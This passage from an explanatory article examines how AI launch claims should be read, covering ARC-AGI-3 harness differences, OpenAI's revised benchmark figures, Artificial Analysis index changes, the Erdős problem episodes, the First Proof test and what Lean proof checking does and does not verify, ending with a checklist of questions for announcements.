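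| High | 54.8% ($40,700) | 99.9% ($18,800) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,200) | 98.0% ($21,300) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,800) | 96.7% ($23,500) |

The choice of harness made far more difference than the amount of reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why in July. At that time, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's settings kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, which raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

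Unlike the hand-built harness that worked on one game and failed on another, these settings contain no knowledge of the benchmark. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general settings that any customer can use and rejects harnesses made for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The provider's harness relies on documented features that anyone paying for OpenAI's programming interface can switch on, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* described it as inaccessible to rival developers. So the 99.9% fairly measures what a customer could get from Astra on these games. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because it comes from the standard harness, which is the same for all of them.

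OpenAI's results table compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol had used the standard harness. Under equal conditions, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. A footnote mentioned Astra's different harness, but many readers never saw it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat.

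The scores with the provider's settings are harder to compare fairly, because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games and Astra's 99.9% came from the hidden ones. The foundation's paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. Either way, Astra was much better than a model OpenAI had been selling only weeks earlier.

The comparison with people also needs care. In the provider's harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, and the foundation recruited them from the general public without selecting for puzzle skill. Astra also cost far more than the human testers, at about $342 a game in the 99.9% run. The foundation paid testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one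 they finished, which is about $70 per solution even for a game that only two of ten people finished.

ARC Prize was reasonably independent. AI companies are among its donors, but it discloses their gifts, doesn't let them see the hidden games, and has three outside academics review its methods. But it ran each setting only once, so small differences between rows may be due to chance. The standard-harness score was higher with no reasoning than with low effort, which suggests the results are fairly erratic.

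The foundation described Astra as "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not claim it was AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and most real work has neither. The result is still a large, independently measured advance in learning unfamiliar games.

### The revised figures

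OpenAI published the announcement shortly after 2 p.m. New York time, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon. Forlini compared archived copies and found that several other scores had changed.

| Score | First version | Later that day | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, false statements in OpenAI's own test | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, the same test | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Sol, ExploitBench with recent flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
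| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

The changes to the FrontierMath scores made Astra look better against its rivals for a while. But OpenAI also raised Sol's ExploitBench score, which made Astra's improvement look smaller, and raised two Anthropic scores on a health benchmark. A company that only wanted to flatter its new model would not have raised those scores.

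Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score also changed, from 98.6% in a draft that journalists received to 99.9% in the published version. The foundation's results were 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI had probably picked the best of six settings, in line with its footnote that scores are "the maximum at any effort". The choice hardly mattered here because all six results were above 96%. In the standard harness, choosing the best setting instead of the worst would have added 45 points.

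The FrontierMath changes are less dramatic than they look. Every score OpenAI gave for this test is a multiple of 1/41, which suggests the test had 41 problems. If so, Fable 5.1's fall from 87.8% to 78% came from four problems, and Astra's 97.6% meant it missed one. Astra was well ahead in every version.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the changes might reflect "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI thought such changes were normal, because the model and its settings are still changing in the last days before a launch. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI didn't say what it had changed in each test. Chen wants companies to publish that information whenever they revise a score.

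The figures for false statements are the hardest to use. Reuel and Hardy pointed out that OpenAI's technical report on Astra didn't give the number of questions in the test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, also found an improvement, but its rates were much higher because its questions are meant to probe the limits of a model's knowledge. Astra's rate of false answers on those questions was 51%, down from 92% for Sol. Astra seems to invent things less often than Sol, but neither 4.2% nor 51% is a good guess at how often it will do so in someone's daily work.

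### A flat score that rose within days

Artificial Analysis also combines its tests into a single Intelligence Index. On launch day, Astra scored 61 on it, the same as Sol and about five points behind Fable 5.1. Astra cost 75% more per task than Sol, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's own table included the index scores, 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol, which are hard to reconcile with the claim that Astra was the world's most intelligent model.

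The next day the firm changed the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had brought forward parts of a revision it had planned for months. It removed a science test on which the best models all scored near the maximum, added two tests of office work, and doubled the weight of held-out material to 40%. Astra led Sol by four points on the revised index. Within the week, the firm made further changes that raised the held-out share to 45%. Sol then scored 47 and Astra scored 53, which put it level with Fable 5.1.

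The index changed just after a launch, but the timing is less suspicious because the change favoured tests that OpenAI could not prepare for. Two tests account for much of the new gap. Astra scored 19 points more than Sol on a harder version of Terminal-Bench, which involves doing long technical jobs by typing commands to a computer. That test has a weight of 10%, so the difference adds about 1.9 points to the index. The fall in false answers, with a weight of 5%, adds about two more. The old index had missed much of the improvement, partly because some of its tests were too easy to separate the best models.

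The launch-day result was still correct for the tests it used, and Astra did get worse at some things. On a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, it scored about 45 Elo points below Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that means a grader would prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 44% of the time. On the new test of long office projects, Astra gained about 90 points, enough to win about 63% of comparisons. The test most like a buyer's own work is more useful to that buyer than the index.

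Index scores also can't be compared across versions of the index. Astra has scored 61, 53 and, on a later version, 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. News reports that called its score flat were out of date within a day, and anyone who saw only the later 53 might have thought the model had got worse.

Independent reruns supported some of OpenAI's other figures. On AutomationBench, which tests business tasks across several applications, OpenAI reported that Astra completed 41.4%. Artificial Analysis ran Astra on 657 held-out tasks and found that it completed 41.6%. Artificial Analysis's headline score for the same runs was 68.5%, because that score includes partial credit. Both numbers are correct, but someone deciding whether to leave Astra unsupervised needs the completion rate.

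OpenAI charged two and a half times as much for Astra's input and output as for Sol's. Astra used fewer words per task, so the cost per task rose by only about 60% on the revised index. At $3.26 a task, Astra still cost less than half as much as Fable 5.1, which had the same score. The claim that Astra was a better model than Sol still holds, but Astra was more expensive to use, and at least one other model matched its score, so it was not clearly "the world's most intelligent" model.

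### The ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many hundreds of problems for others to solve. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, lists them on a website and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Mark Sellke of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had helped him and a colleague find solutions to ten problems "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

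Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant that he personally knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that already contained one. The Decoder reported that the researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) later explained that, for every problem listed as open, they had asked GPT-5 to find an existing solution or report any significant partial progress. They had run a literature search, but the ambiguous word "found" made it sound like a mathematical discovery.

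The search itself was useful because mathematicians in different fields often describe the same problem in different words, so a keyword search can miss a solution. GPT-5 could start from the problem itself. Scientific American reported that AI tools had since helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly by finding old results but often by combining known theorems into new proofs.

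Even a correct new proof can be less impressive than it sounds. The mathematician Terence Tao warns that Erdős problems differ enormously in difficulty and that nobody has seriously tried many of the easier ones, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. A problem that has been open for 50 years may have had no serious attempt. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems, and another program checked the proofs. One of the problems, number 397, turned out to match a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

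It would also have been a mistake to conclude from the 2025 episode that AI couldn't solve such problems. In spring 2026, an amateur named Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem, and the model produced a solution that mathematicians considered significant, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). Weil's claim was false about GPT-5 but would have been much closer to the truth about models released a few months later.

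### First Proof

One way to rule out a literature search is to use problems whose solutions nobody has published. Eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, did this in February 2026 in a test called First Proof:

1. They chose ten questions that had come up in their own research and that they had already answered, each with a proof of about five pages or less.
2. They posted the questions and an encrypted file of the answers, so that nobody could read the answers early and they could not change them later.
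3. They gave AI developers and everyone else about a week to try.
4. They released the key to the file, and experts compared the attempts with the real proofs.

In the organisers' own trials, the best public models solved two of the ten problems. Even these precautions were imperfect, because a nearly identical proof of one of the two turned out to exist already.

The companies did better with their internal systems. Google DeepMind's Aletheia answered six of the ten questions. Most expert reviewers judged each answer correct, though they disagreed about one. OpenAI submitted attempts at all ten and at first thought six were probably right. After outside mathematicians examined them, it accepted that one of the six was wrong.

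These results are good evidence that the systems could do some original research mathematics, because they could hardly have copied the answers. The results don't allow a precise comparison between companies, because there were only ten questions and the organisers set no common limit on computing power or human help. OpenAI's staff had suggested approaches to its model and sometimes chosen the best of several attempts. OpenAI's own mathematicians had also believed a wrong proof, so even an honest and expert company can announce a result it hasn't achieved.

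### What a proof checker verifies

A proof checker removes most of that risk. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, along with a computer-checked proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a program to follow.

The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each mention three of them. The task is to decide whether any choice of values meets every condition. Trying every choice takes up to 2^*n* attempts, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. Faster methods were known, but the hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. To refute it, OpenAI's system had to give a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

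No benchmark could have established this. A program might solve a million puzzles quickly and still be slow on some larger puzzle that nobody had tried, while the claim covers puzzles of every size. Only a proof can do that. Lean checks one as follows:

1. Somebody writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof, breaking it into steps that Lean can follow.
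3. A small program at the core of Lean confirms that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results.
4. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

The checker applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof or how confident they were, so readers don't have to weigh a developer's motives when judging whether the theorem is true. They only have to check the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof, but they have to read it carefully. A careless statement can be easy to prove and mean something other than its author intended. In Lean, for example, 2 minus 3 equals 0 if the user declares both numbers as natural numbers.

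Lean also can't check whether a result is new or important. It would have accepted a proof of problem 397 even though the problem had appeared on the Chinese test years before. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was clearly new, because many researchers had built other results on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. It also had support beyond Lean, since Anthropic posted a refutation of its own and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers had published simpler proofs within days.

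The proof establishes the theorem but doesn't guarantee a fast program. A method can be faster than ordinary software on enormous puzzles and still be slower on every puzzle that people need to solve. The proof also leaves open P versus NP, the more famous question of whether problems like 3-SAT have methods that are fast in a much stronger sense.

A checked proof also doesn't show how many attempts failed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that records failures as well as successes. Bloom chose 68 important Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, and Epoch gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. A solution counted only if Lean accepted it. An early version of Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

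Epoch then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different setups, and the total number of problems solved rose to five. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. But all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. If a company published only the five proofs and their individual costs, its report would be true, but readers would still expect far too much from the next attempt.

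Requiring proofs in Lean also hid some of what the models could do. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points, its ordinary written proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A model might therefore find a correct proof and still fail Epoch's test, so failing the test is weaker evidence about a model's ability than passing it.

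Few other fields have anything like a proof checker, because few can write down in advance everything that counts as success. Programmers come closest, since they can prove that code meets a formal description, but somebody has to write that description, and most software has none. They usually run tests instead, which check only the cases that someone thought of. A doctor can't prove that a treatment works without trying it on patients, and no rule decides whether a business plan or legal advice is good. For claims in those fields, held-out tests and measured use are the best evidence, and both take longer than reading a theorem.

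### Questions to ask about an announcement

1. **What did the developer leave out of the demonstration?** Google's 2023 video omitted the typed hints.
2. **Could the model have seen the tasks or answers before?** Astra scored 100% on old software flaws and 39% on recent ones.
3. **Did the older or rival model take the test under the same conditions?** OpenAI set Astra's 99.9% beside a 7.8% from a different harness.
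4. **How many attempts did the developer make, and what did the failures cost?** Astra's five Erdős solutions took more than $220,000 of computing.
5. **Has an outsider tested the version that customers can buy, and at what price?** Artificial Analysis confirmed Astra's score on business tasks and found that it cost more per task than Sol.
6. **Is the result new, and who would know?** Bloom could have corrected the GPT-5 claim before OpenAI's staff posted it.
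7. **Who looked for mistakes?** OpenAI's count of correct First Proof answers fell from six to five after outsiders read them.
8. **If a computer checked the result, what exactly did it check?** Lean confirmed that 3-SAT has a faster method in theory, which doesn't mean that anyone has a faster program.
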